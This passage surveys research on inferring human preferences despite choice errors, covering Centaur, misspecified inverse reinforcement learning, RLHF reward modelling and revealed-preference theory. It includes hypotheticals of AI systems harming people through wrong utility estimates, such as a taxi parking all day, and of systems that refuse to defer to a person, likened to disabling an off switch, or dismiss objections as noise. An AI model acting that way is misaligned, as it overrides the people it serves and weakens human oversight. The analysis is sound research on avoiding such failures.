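A learner can often predict choices better if it doesn't try to separate preferences from errors. Peterson and colleagues used neural networks and their collection of gambles to search for theories of choice. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, extended prediction well beyond gambles by training a language model on written records of psychology experiments. According to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), these records contain over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The model, also called Centaur, predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments, a result that the critical paper *Centaur: A model without a theory* also acknowledges.

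A perfect model of this kind would predict that the phone customer picks the better plan 88% of the time in the easy pair and 73% in the hard one. These predictions contain no utilities. If confusing charges often lead the customer to pick the worse plan, an accurate model predicts those mistakes too. A learner would still need an error model to infer the customer's preferences from the predictions, and would have to choose between the same rows of the first table.

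Published criticism of Centaur mostly concerns whether it explains how people think, but some also applies to learning what they want. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that it would probably fit any data with statistical regularities, even data that didn't come from humans. If so, its accuracy is not evidence that it has identified people's goals.

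*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines a task in which a person's first choice affects which options they see next, and only the second choice can bring a reward. Some people plan ahead, some repeat first choices that were followed by a reward, and many do a bit of both. When the model Centaur played the task itself, its behaviour varied between planning and repetition in much the same way, although it has no explicit mechanism for planning. It gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 60%. An estimate of someone's preferences should depend on whether they missed a reward because they failed to plan or because they did not care about it, but a model can reproduce the behaviour without representing that difference.

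Accuracy on past experiments is also a poor guide to unfamiliar situations. *Centaur: A model without a theory* reports that simple changes to an experiment, or absurd instructions, can make Centaur behave in ways no human would. Science (2025) reported similar complaints from cognitive scientists, including that Centaur remembers far too many digits and responds faster than any person could. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises the possibility that Centaur predicts answers without using the task as people do. This matters because acting on a person's preferences often means offering them something new.

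### Checks beyond predictive accuracy

A learner can test a method on simulated people whose utilities it knows, to see whether the method recovers them. Suppose it simulates the phone customer with precisions of 2 and 0.5. The model with one precision will then estimate that the easy pair's gap is twice the hard pair's, which is wrong. But if the simulated customer has the same precision for both pairs, the model will pass. So the test is informative only if some of the simulated people err in ways the model does not assume. Bobu and colleagues included such people when they compared LESS with the logit rule, and each method did better on people who matched its assumptions.

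Real people's utilities are unknown, but a learner can make a choice easier without changing what is at stake. Suppose a website sets out the hard pair of plans as clearly as the easy pair, which raises the customer's precision there from 0.5 to 2. The customer now picks the better plan 98% of the time. The three models that fitted the original choices perfectly make very different predictions:

| Model | Hard pair, original layout | Hard pair, clear layout |
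|---|---|---|
| One precision, any gaps | 73% | 73% |
| Two precisions, gaps fixed at 1 to 2 | 73% | 98% |
| Two precisions, gaps fixed at 5 to 1 | 73% | 60% |

The exact figures assume that the clear layout makes the two pairs equally easy, but any large improvement would count against the first and third models. Wendle (2025), in *Complexity and Choice under Risk*, varied complexity in a similar way by showing payments in tokens with different exchange rates, so the same dollar amount could appear as different numbers of tokens. This affected how complex people found the choices. A researcher also has to check that such a change affects what people choose, since they can find a question harder and still answer it the same way.

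Giving people more time is sometimes less useful. If extra time doubles the customer's precision in both pairs, they pick the better plan 98% of the time in the easy pair and 88% in the hard one, and all three models predict these same rates. More time can expose a habit, as with the driver who usually takes the motorway. But it separates gaps from precisions only if it raises precision more in one pair than in the other and the learner knows how much more.

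Questions with known answers can supply the missing information. Suppose the customer also earns a reward for identifying the cheaper of two plans for someone else, and the amount at stake is always worth 1 to them. If they are right 88% of the time when the plans resemble the easy pair and 62% of the time when they resemble the hard pair, their precision is 2 for the easy pair and 0.5 for the hard pair. Dividing the log-odds of their own choices, 2 and 1, by these precisions gives the correct gaps of 1 and 2. Enke and Shubatt's index relies on the same idea, which fails if people try harder on questions with known answers than on their own choices, or the reverse.

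It also helps to compare the estimates from several error models that fit about equally well. The three models that fit the choices perfectly all rank the plans within each pair the same way, but they differ on which pair matters more. The learner can trust the rankings more, but not completely, because the models could share a mistake, such as not allowing for habit.

Assuming equal noise can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose two groups would both pay £3 for an extra gigabyte of data, but one group's choices are half as noisy. If a researcher assumes equal noise in both groups, the estimated weights on data and price will both be twice as large for the less noisy group, and its members will seem to care more about data. Dividing the weight on data by the weight on price gives £3 for both groups. Davis, Burton and Kragt, in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete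 Choice Analysis*, use two real surveys to show that arbitrary conventions about the size of the noise change the reported weights, and they give examples of published papers that overlook this.

### When better prediction does help

If a learner's error model is right, better prediction usually brings its estimate closer to the person's preferences. For example, if the learner knows that the phone customer's precision is 0.5 in the hard pair, a prediction of 80% implies a gap of 2.8, 75% implies 2.2, and the correct 73% implies the true gap of 2. Poor predictions can also help reveal a mistake in the model. The model that predicted 69% and 83% had the right ratio of gaps, but its prediction errors showed that something else was wrong, in this case its use of a single precision.

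When the error model is uncertain, how much a better fit reveals about preferences depends on where the model's added flexibility comes from. Enke and Shubatt improved the fit by adding one parameter that linked precision to an index from a separate task. If they had instead given each problem its own precision, they could have matched almost any choice rate above one half for the option their model rated higher, whatever tastes they had assumed. They would then have learned nothing about those tastes from the better fit.

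An accurate predictor can also help researchers find what a simpler model leaves out. Centaur's developers used Centaur this way on an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts who differed in reliability. A language model had suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fit the choices better than the three rules in the original study, but worse than Centaur did. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

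The developers then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted well. In these, people picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A rule that blended the number of ratings with the experts' reliability scored 71.7, as good as Centaur. The rule shows how much each consideration mattered, but not whether people counted ratings because they thought the majority was likely to be right or because counting was easier than weighing each expert's reliability. Displaying that reliability more clearly could help to separate the two explanations.

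## What does a wrong model of human error cost a system that acts on it?

The harm from a wrong model of human error depends on how the system uses the utilities it learns. The learner that assumed a single precision for both pairs of phone plans estimated utility gaps of 2 in the easy pair and 1 in the hard pair, when the true gaps were 1 and 2. If a system uses these estimates to pick a plan within each pair, the customer loses nothing, because the better plan has the higher estimate in both pairs. If it can switch the customer to the better plan in only one pair, it will choose the easy pair, and the customer will gain 1 instead of 2.

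The harm can be far greater when a system searches for whatever has the highest estimated utility. Suppose a passenger values reaching their destination at 10 and loses 0.01 for every minute the taxi spends parked on the way, but a learner wrongly estimates that each parked minute adds 0.01. A self-driving taxi that uses this estimate and can wait up to a day will park for 1,440 minutes, because waiting seems to add 14.4 to the value of the trip. The wait actually subtracts 14.4, which is more than the trip was worth to the passenger.

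A taxi that only imitated human drivers would not park all day, because none of them did. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also distinguish copying people's behaviour from finding out what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what someone does. Whether the inferred rewards are the person's real ones matters a great deal for finding out what the person wants, but not for copying the behaviour.

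### Learning a reward from comparisons

Developers of language models fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They usually treat these scores as the utilities in the logit rule.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, note that developers typically use one fixed precision β for every person and every comparison. Christiano and colleagues (2017) also allowed for lapses by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without that assumption, the probability that someone chooses an answer scoring 10 points lower than the other is about 1 in 22,000 instead of about 5%, so a single slip can distort the scores.

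Neither version can correct a mistake that most people make. If 75% of people prefer the worse of two answers, the best-fitting scores put that answer ahead by ln(3)/β. Changing β changes the size of the lead but not its direction. Training then amplifies the mistake, because a language model that maximises its score will give the worse answer nearly every time, not just 75% of the time.

The logit rule also leaves out the effect that other options on the menu, such as decoys, have on a choice. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues replace it with a model in which people combine a noisy impression of each option's utility with noisy comparisons of its attributes. On hotel choices designed to produce decoy and similar effects, this cut the prediction error (negative log-likelihood) from 573 to 536. On choices between cars, a simpler rule that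 adjusts the weight of each attribute to the menu did slightly better. As with the phone plans, a better fit does not by itself show that the utilities are right.

### Giving less weight to biased answers

Horter and colleagues try to correct common mistakes by varying the precision. A second language model, acting as a judge, estimates the probability D that the answer a person chose reflects a cognitive bias. The precision for that choice is then

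β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which the precision falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, for example, a choice with a D of 0.1 gets a precision of 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02.

Suppose three people choose the biased answer for every one who chooses the correct answer. If the two scores start out equal, each choice raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other in proportion to the precision assigned to that choice. The correct answer ends up ahead if its precision is more than three times that of the biased answer. This is possible only because the precision depends on which answer the person chose. If it depended only on how misleading the question was, both answers would get the same precision and the majority would still win. In effect, β becomes a weight that reflects the judge's opinion of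 the choice instead of a measure of how reliably someone chooses.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 multiple-choice problems covering 29 biases. They simulated the human choices, marking the biased answer as preferred in a set proportion of cases. The table shows how often the language model answered new problems correctly after training. Before training, it answered 42.4% correctly.

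| Biased choices for each correct one | Fixed precision | Varying precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased choices for each correct one, other fixed precisions and random precisions did about as badly as the fixed precision in the table. In a smaller test of 21 problems, the result was 49% with varying precision and 9–10% without it.

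The gain in accuracy depended heavily on how reliably the judge recognised each bias. Compared with a fixed precision, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it recognised less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find cases where the judge's verdicts were systematically backwards, and reversed them.

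These problems have correct answers, so it is reasonable to treat some choices as mistakes. But most comparisons between chatbot answers are partly a matter of taste, so a judge could overrule a preference the person really has. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism. The judge supplies what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, and the quality of the method's results depends on how good that assumption is.

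### When small errors stay small

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters whether an almost correct one is good enough. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one about errors in the inferred reward. Neither result bounds the loss from acting on that reward, because in some environments, like the taxi's, tiny errors in reward cause large losses.

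When people can choose from a continuous range of actions, a model can describe their behaviour almost perfectly in every situation and still lead to a badly wrong inference. Suppose people set a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and some like low settings while others like high ones. A learner sees one person choose 0.9 and reasonably infers that they like high settings. But suppose that people who like the very lowest settings are also a billion times more drawn to an interval a trillionth wide around 0.9. They land in it less than once in a thousand choices, so the learner's model describes their behaviour almost perfectly. Yet a choice inside that interval is overwhelming evidence that the person likes low settings.

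Hong and colleagues regard this as a contrived case, because the person's quirk has to coincide with the very action that the learner happened to observe. Their encouraging result rules out such quirks by assuming that behaviour is strongly log-concave in the reward. Roughly, this means that making chocolate more rewarding never leads someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. On average over possible datasets,

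squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model.

The constant c measures how sharply choice probabilities respond to the reward, and it can be small even for the ordinary logit rule. With two options and a precision of 1, c is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of choosing the better option at the largest reward gap the learner considers. If the largest gap is 1, 2/c is about 10. If it is 3, 2/c is about 44, because people then choose so consistently that a small change in their behaviour implies a large change in the gap. Someone who picks the better option 92% of the time instead of the expected 95% will seem to have a gap of 2.4 instead of 3.

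Hong and colleagues also tested this in a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's location from how people flew. The ten players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and treated its behaviour as the true human behaviour. They then gave the learner a series of error models, ranging from near-perfect flying to the imitation program itself. The closer the model was to the imitation program, the more accurately the learner located the pad, with no sudden jumps in error. This is a fairly easy test, because the learner had only one number to infer and the best model was correct by construction.

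### Which errors are harmless?

Skalse and Abate approach the problem from the other direction, by asking which errors in the model do no harm at all. They treat two reward functions as equivalent if they rank every policy (every complete plan of behaviour) in the same order. They prove that this happens only when the two differ by some combination of three changes:

- multiplying all rewards by the same positive number;
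- adding a bonus for entering a situation and taking it back on leaving, with an adjustment if later rewards count for less;
- moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average.

Suppose an error model would find the right ranking if people behaved exactly as it assumes. Using it on someone who behaves differently is harmless only if that person's behaviour matches what the model predicts for a reward function equivalent to their own. A precision that is wrong by the same factor everywhere meets this condition, because it only multiplies all the rewards by a constant. The driver's habit doesn't meet it, because it makes the coast road look worse than the motorway.

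Even a wrong scale is harmless only if the system has nothing else, such as a £2 fee, to weigh against the learned utilities.

The 2022 analysis classifies errors only as harmless or harmful. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, also measure the size of the errors. They argue that Hong and colleagues use a poor measure of distance between rewards. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance but changes no decision. The taxi's estimate of +0.01, however, is close to the true −0.01 but leads to the opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate's measure removes differences that cannot affect the ranking and puts both reward functions on the same scale. It runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for exactly opposed rewards. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

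The two papers are compatible. Hong and colleagues bound the average error for one true reward under an assumption that Skalse and Abate consider opaque, while Skalse and Abate look for guarantees that hold for every reward function the learner considers possible. Near ties make such guarantees hard to get. If the only two options differ in reward by 0.01 and the precision is 1, the person chooses the better one 50.25% of the time, and a change of half a percentage point reverses the inferred ranking. This reversal is the largest possible error on Skalse and Abate's measure. It is serious if the person cares a lot but chooses very imprecisely, and minor if they barely care, but the learner cannot tell from the choices which is the case.

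Collecting more data does not solve the problem. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) studies a learner that watches an expert in several environments and then acts in them. If the expert behaves exactly as the learner assumes, the learner's loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. If the expert behaves as if they had a slightly different reward, the bound on the loss gains a term that more demonstrations do not remove. This term is proportional to the expert's largest shortfall from optimal behaviour in any of the environments.

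When the learner is wrong only about the expert's precision, the shortfall grows at most with the square of the mismatch, so a 20% mismatch can cause up to four times the shortfall of a 10% one. This mismatch is harmless under Skalse and Abate's test, but it causes a shortfall here because Villin and colleagues assume that the system also randomises its actions, and rewards on the wrong scale make it randomise too much or too little.

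The bound holds only if a single, slightly different reward explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. It would not cover someone who looks only three steps ahead, because their choices imply one set of preferences when the best prize is near and another when it is far away.

### When irrational behaviour is more informative

People's biases can help a learner that models them correctly, as the example of the optimist near the hole showed. *Human irrationality* uses simulations to measure how much they help. In one task, a driver has to merge into traffic, and the learner must work out which of four reward settings the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead does much the same thing under all four, so the learner typically gives the true setting a probability of 25%, no better than a guess. A driver who plans only three steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if they care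 enough about speed and merges otherwise, so the learner typically gives the true setting a probability of 50%.

Simulated people in 20 small random environments had eight kinds of bias, each at several strengths. For seven of these biases, a learner that modelled the bias correctly made better inferences at some strength than it did from perfectly rational people. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

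When the learner assumed the logit rule instead, its inferences were much worse, and sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. The driver with a 20% habit shows how this can happen. Suppose a learner initially thinks the coast road is equally likely to be better by 1 or worse by 1, and knows that the precision is 1. The coast road is in fact better, and the driver takes it on 4 days out of 10. The table shows the probability the learner then gives to the coast road being better.

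| What the learner does | After 10 days | After 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the driver's choices | 50% | 50% |
| Assumes the plain logit rule | 12% | about 2 in a billion |
| Allows for the habit | 98% | almost 100% |

With the wrong error model, more evidence makes the learner more certain of something false.

An approximately correct model may be enough. In many of the simulations, a learner given the type of bias but not its strength still did better than one that assumed the logit rule. A learner that modeled people as short-sighted, but in the wrong way, also did better. All these results come from simulated people with one bias each, while real people have several at once.

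### People who are still learning

Someone who is still learning what they like will make choices that don't reflect their eventual preferences. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that if a film service simply recommends whatever such a user chose last, and each choice is worth between 0 and 1, the service's total loss is at most 1 more than the user's own.

This works only while the user's favourite is available. If a user soon settles on thrillers and never goes back to comedies, the service may recommend badly once the thrillers run out.

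If the user instead keeps making errors according to the logit rule, the service can recover the gap in value between the two genres. The continuing mistakes make the gap measurable, and the user's uninformed early choices matter less and less. Suppose a user with a precision of 1 chooses at random between thrillers and comedies for the first 100 films, and then learns that thrillers are better by 1. The estimated gap is typically about 0.89 after 1,000 films and 0.99 after 10,000.

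### When to defer to a fallible person

A system that may have misread someone's preferences can propose an action and let the person decide. Suppose a proposal is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting without asking yields 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the person judges proposals correctly with probability q, whether they are good or bad, deferring yields

0.6q − 0.4(1 − q) = q − 0.4.

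Deferring is therefore better when q exceeds 0.6. More generally, if the system assigns a probability p of at least one half to the proposal being good, acting yields 2p − 1 and deferring yields p + q − 1. The system should defer when q is greater than p, that is, when the person is more likely to be right than the system.

When the stakes are unequal, the system's best choice depends on why the person makes mistakes. Suppose a proposal is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and the person approves good proposals 80% of the time. Acting without asking yields −1.1 on average, so the system should not act alone. If the person follows the logit rule, they almost never miss a harm as large as 20, and deferring to them yields 0.72. But if the harm lies several steps ahead and the person looks far enough to see it only half the time, deferring yields 0.72 − 1 = −0.28, and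 the system should drop the proposal without asking.

Benavoli and colleagues analyse this decision for a system that has learned a person's utilities from comparisons, like the assistant with the risotto. It can carry out a new proposal, keep to the status quo, or let the person choose between them. They prove four results:

| | The person never errs | The person's choices are noisy |
|---|---|---|
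| The system is certain of the utilities | Deferring is as good as any alternative | Deferring is never best |
| The system is uncertain | Deferring is always best | It depends on the amounts of uncertainty and noise |

A system that is certain of a person's utilities gains nothing by deferring to that person's noisy choices, because it expects every disagreement to be the person's mistake. Suppose instead that the system is uncertain. It believes that a proposal is better than the status quo by 0.2 on average, and that the noise on each option has a standard deviation of 0.5. The benefit of deferring then depends on how unsure the system is about the 0.2.

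| Standard deviation of the system's belief | Acting | Deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

If consulting a person carries a penalty, a system that is certain of the person's utilities will not defer, even if the person never errs. Benavoli and colleagues equate refusing to defer with disabling an off switch, and recommend against systems that keep only a single best estimate of the utilities. In 1,000 simulations, such a system never deferred, while systems that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

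Wrongly treating choices as noisy also makes deferring to people look less worthwhile. In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues prove that people who must choose between options they cannot compare will appear boundedly rational, since they may answer differently each time. A system that mistook this inconsistency for error would give their decisions too little weight.

Tracking uncertainty about utilities does not protect a person if the error model is wrong, because the system can become confident in the wrong utilities. After 100 days, the learner that assumed the plain logit rule assigns a probability close to 1 to the driver preferring the motorway. If it controls the car, it will take the motorway every day without asking and treat any objection as noise, so the driver gets a utility of 0 per trip. Without the system, the driver would take the coast road 40% of the time and get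 an average of 0.4 per trip. A system that allowed for the driver's habit would take the coast road every day, giving the driver 1 per trip.

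## Which preferences should count when choices vary?

The driver who takes the motorway out of habit makes a mistake only because the coast road is worth 1 more in the example. Real people's options don't come with known values, so any learner that treats some choices as mistakes needs a criterion for what a mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot provide one. Some economists hold that people have stable preferences, which they reveal when they choose under good conditions. Critics answer that a person may have no preference until someone asks for one. Another view is that people can have good reasons to vary their choices, in which case there may be no mistake to correct.

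### Choices made under better conditions

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, start with the strict rule that option A is better than option B for a person only if they never choose B when A is available. This rule cannot rank options in a circle, however erratic the person's choices are. If A were better than B, B better than C and C better than A, the person could not choose any of the three from a menu containing them all, but they have to choose something.

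The rule never contradicts a choice, but a single mistaken choice is enough to stop it from ranking two options. If someone picks A over B 999 times in 1,000, the rule leaves the two unranked. It would eventually rank no options if choices followed the logit rule, which gives even a terrible option some chance of being chosen.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow the learner to set aside suspect choices, meaning those in which the person misunderstood what was on offer. Suppose someone chooses A when they hear both options described, but B when part of the description is in writing. If they had to read it in a dark room, the learner should go by the choice of A. A mistake, on this definition, is a suspect choice that the person's non-suspect choices contradict. For example, American visitors to Britain make a mistake when they look left and step in front of a car, because they misjudge the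 traffic and do not want to be hit.

Evidence that a choice is suspect has to come from something other than the choice itself, such as a test of what the person knew, their own statement that they overlooked something, or even a brain scan. Many of the errors in earlier sections, such as picking a sandwich without having read the label, would count as suspect by this standard.

Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with going by whatever a person chooses most often. The count depends on which situations the learner includes, and the best conditions for choosing may be rare. For example, a customer who sees nine confusing pages of phone plans and one clear page may choose best on the clear one.

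Asking people which of their own choices should count does not resolve the question either. Suppose someone plans on Sunday to eat fruit on Wednesday, but on Wednesday wants cake. If they say on Sunday that the plan should count, that answer is itself a choice made days before the cake is on offer, just as the plan was.

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, consider cases where neither set of conditions is clearly better and the learner sees each person choose only once. In their example, 40% of an internet company's customers let it use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. If the company assigns the policies at random, and a default only ever pulls people towards itself, the 40% who opt in would share their data under either policy, and the 35% who opt out would refuse under either. So 75% of customers choose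 consistently, and 40/75 of these, or 53%, prefer to share. The other 25% follow the default, so their choices do not show what they prefer.

The assumption about defaults matters because, if some people react against them, most customers could prefer one option even though most choose the other under both policies.

Goldin and Reck apply the method to a large American health care and insurance company that changed its pension plan from opt-in to opt-out in 1998. Enrolment among new employees was 49.1% under opt-in and 85.9% under opt-out. By the same arithmetic, 63.2% of employees chose consistently, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol.

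The estimate of what the remaining employees want depends on why the default sways them. If they have the same preferences as consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay, 71% of them would prefer to enrol. If people follow the default whenever too little is at stake to be worth the effort of deciding, the estimate falls to 56%. For the whole workforce, the two assumptions give 75% and 69%, so in this case both imply that most employees want the pension.

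Goldin and Reck suggest varying something that makes people more susceptible to the default without changing what they want. Time pressure could provide further evidence in this way. People who become consistent when it is removed reveal preferences that the pressure had hidden.

The method's weak point is its assumption that people who choose consistently choose what they prefer. Someone who is too impatient to save may refuse the pension under both policies, and the method will treat this refusal as a real preference. It would make the same error with the rationally inattentive driver who never takes the coast road.

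### Is there a preference to recover?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to any attempt to work out what people would choose if they reasoned without error. They argue that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists can explain the shell's lapses of attention and self-control, they say, but nobody has explained how the agent inside would arrive at a complete and consistent set of preferences.

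Their example is Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't determine which is better for him all things considered, he can take the more prominent one without an error of reasoning. Removing Joe's limitations would then leave his choices just as dependent on the display.

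The statistician L. J. Savage gave an example from his own choices. When first asked, he preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. These two preferences are inconsistent with expected utility theory. After rewriting the gambles as prizes on a hundred numbered tickets, he decided that both questions posed essentially the same choice, and he reversed his second answer, which he regarded as an error.

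Infante and colleagues accept that Savage's revised preferences fitted the theory. But they see no reason to think that his revision was the only correct way to resolve the conflict, or that ordinary people who give Savage's original answers secretly hold the revised preferences.

Experiments also suggest that people construct preferences while they are choosing. Infante and colleagues describe one from 1990 in which some students received a coffee mug and could sell it, while others could choose between a mug and money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the sellers valued the mug at a median of $7.12 and the choosers at $3.12. In another experiment, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Among those whose snack would arrive at the same time of day, workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, were more likely to pick something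 unhealthy. The psychological explanation doesn't indicate which answer is correct in either case.

Consistent choices don't guarantee that a person had the preference beforehand. Bernheim and Rangel discuss coherent arbitrariness, in which drawing people's attention to an arbitrary number changes what they choose, but their choices are consistent with each other as long as the number stays the same. A learner that observed such a person's choices with only one number would infer consistent utilities and see no sign that they depended on the number.

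This evidence shows that circumstances affect choices, but not that people have no underlying preferences. Shubatt and Yang explained a similar reversal, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another, by stable values and noisy comparisons. The criticism is also weaker when there is an objective standard. Infante and colleagues agree that a household that pays more than it needs to for identical energy has probably made a mistake. Someone who chooses the more expensive of two phone plans for another person has probably made one too, but there is no such standard for choosing between cake and fruit.

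Bernheim and Rangel can reply that they never assumed a hidden preference, since they define what is better for a person by what the person chooses. If the two mug prices came from one person, their rule would rank the mug above $3 and below $8 but would not rank it against amounts in between. Infante and colleagues consider this rather unhelpful on its own. Setting aside suspect choices would narrow the unranked range, but they see that as another attempt to purify preferences.

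*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence, based on the idea that rationality could mean either reasoning correctly or having attitudes that fit together. On the second meaning, a learner can ask which preferences would fit a person's other attitudes without supposing that any part of their mind has already worked them out. For example, if someone cares about their health, knows that sugar binges damage it and regrets each one, their preference for the binge is the attitude that does not fit. This seems a good answer for people with regrets, but it does not help with Joe, whose other attitudes may favour neither the cake nor the fruit.

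### When varying is reasonable

Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment is the best-known evidence that people sometimes vary their choices on purpose. When subjects answered the same question three times in a row, knowing it would be repeated, 71% changed their answer at least once. Agranov and Ortoleva designed the experiment to separate three explanations for such changes: fluctuating tastes, mistakes and deliberate randomisation. Tastes are unlikely to change between identical questions asked moments apart, and anyone worried about making a mistake could repeat their last answer.

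Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, report that people who changed their answers when the same question was repeated in a row also tended to change them when other questions came in between. A preference for randomizing may therefore explain some ordinary reversals too.

To see what a person might gain, suppose that one of three answers, drawn at random, will determine their payment. Answering A, B, A gives them A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. Under expected utility theory this mixture is worth

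(2/3)u(A) + (1/3)u(B),

which can never be more than the better of the two. So someone who strictly prefers the mixture is not maximising expected utility, whatever numbers the learner assigns to A and B. They may be hedging, or they may be unwilling to commit themselves to either.

People also randomise when they can do so openly. Agranov and Ortoleva (2023), in *Ranges of Randomization*, gave subjects lists of questions in which one option stayed the same and the other varied, and let them randomise on each question. Most people randomised on most questions, over ranges of value that Agranov and Ortoleva call "very large". If people randomised only at exact ties, they would do so on at most one question in each list.

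But a decision to randomise can itself be noisy. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney ran an experiment to separate the possible explanations for mixing and found that stochastic choice accounted for most of it. A taste for mixtures and incomplete preferences each had some support but explained only a small share. The 71% figure suggests that some reversals are deliberate, but Adeney's result is a reason not to assume that all of them are.

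A person has incomplete preferences when they rank some pairs of options but not others. This can happen when options matter in more than one way. Benavoli and colleagues use the example of an employee at an online shop who must decide whether to refund a customer. Each outcome involves a sum of money and whether the refund follows the shop's policy. Suppose the employee prefers one outcome to another only if it is better in one respect and no worse in the other. An outcome that brings in more money but breaks the policy is then incomparable with one that brings in less but follows it. The employee has no ranking of the two, which is different from considering them equally good.

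In the proof by Benavoli and colleagues, a person who cannot compare two options looks boundedly rational when they have to pick one. If they pick A today and B tomorrow, no ranking fits both choices, so the learner treats at least one as an error. But the person made no error, because neither option was better for them. The contradiction arises because the question did not let them say that they could not compare the options.

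A person can choose each of two options half the time because they fail to notice a difference or because they are torn, but a small improvement to one option affects these two cases differently. An example of such an improvement is adding £50 to the sofa for someone torn between a new sofa and a week in Rome.

- If the two were exactly equal in value and the person could detect any difference, the £50 would settle it.
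- If the person has a discrimination threshold, one £50 may not be enough. But suppose they clearly prefer the sofa with £50 to the sofa alone, and the sofa with £100 to the sofa with £50. The £100 is then worth more than two thresholds, so they must prefer the sofa with £100 to Rome.
- If the sofa and Rome are incomparable, the person can notice and welcome every pound and still be torn.

The test is less clear-cut when choices are noisy. In the example of the child with the bicycle and the pony, a bell can decide one comparison and barely affect another because the second is harder. A learner would have to keep adding money and repeat the question each time. The share of choices for the sofa should rise with every addition, however slowly, if the noise is around a single value, but it could stay flat over a wide range if the options are incomparable. In that case, the share also need not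 start at half.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that a single utility number also leaves out the reasons and values from which people build their preferences, such as whether an action would be kind or fair. They add that people may have no fixed way to trade these values off against each other. For example, two people might each take the train instead of flying seven times in ten, one to reduce emissions and the other for the legroom. From these choices, a learner would assign both people the same utilities. But if the airline introduced a much cleaner plane with the same cramped seats, only the first person would have a reason to switch.

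A learner could handle this case by making utility depend on emissions and legroom instead of on the train and the plane. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly recommend learning the concepts people use to evaluate their options. But that does not provide a rate of exchange between emissions and legroom for someone who has none. They suggest replacing the single number with several, or with a range, and learning rewards only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. Their paper is a broad survey that does not aim to prove any of these claims decisively, and the case for incomparability is stronger as an argument about values than as an explanation of laboratory data.

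### What to do with a 50–50 split

Suppose an assistant orders lunch for someone who has picked soup on five days and salad on five.

If the person has a stable preference but chooses noisily, the assistant should look for conditions that reduce the noise. It could show the menu earlier in the day, lay it out more clearly, or check whether the person knew what was in the soup. If they then pick soup nine times in ten, it should order soup. If the split stays even and nothing suggests a habit or noise that favors one option, the person values the two about equally, and the assistant can order whichever is cheaper.

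If there is no preference to recover, choices made under supposedly better conditions are no closer to a right answer, and more data will not reveal one. Infante and colleagues would still let a doctor turn an unconscious patient's inconsistent survey answers into a consistent set of utilities, because the doctor has to decide somehow. They call this regularisation, and they require that the doctor not present the result as what the patient really wanted. The assistant could likewise adopt a rule, such as ordering the healthier lunch, provided it does not present this as the person's own preference. Sugden instead proposes respecting people's choices without looking for preferences behind them, which here would mean keeping both lunches on offer.

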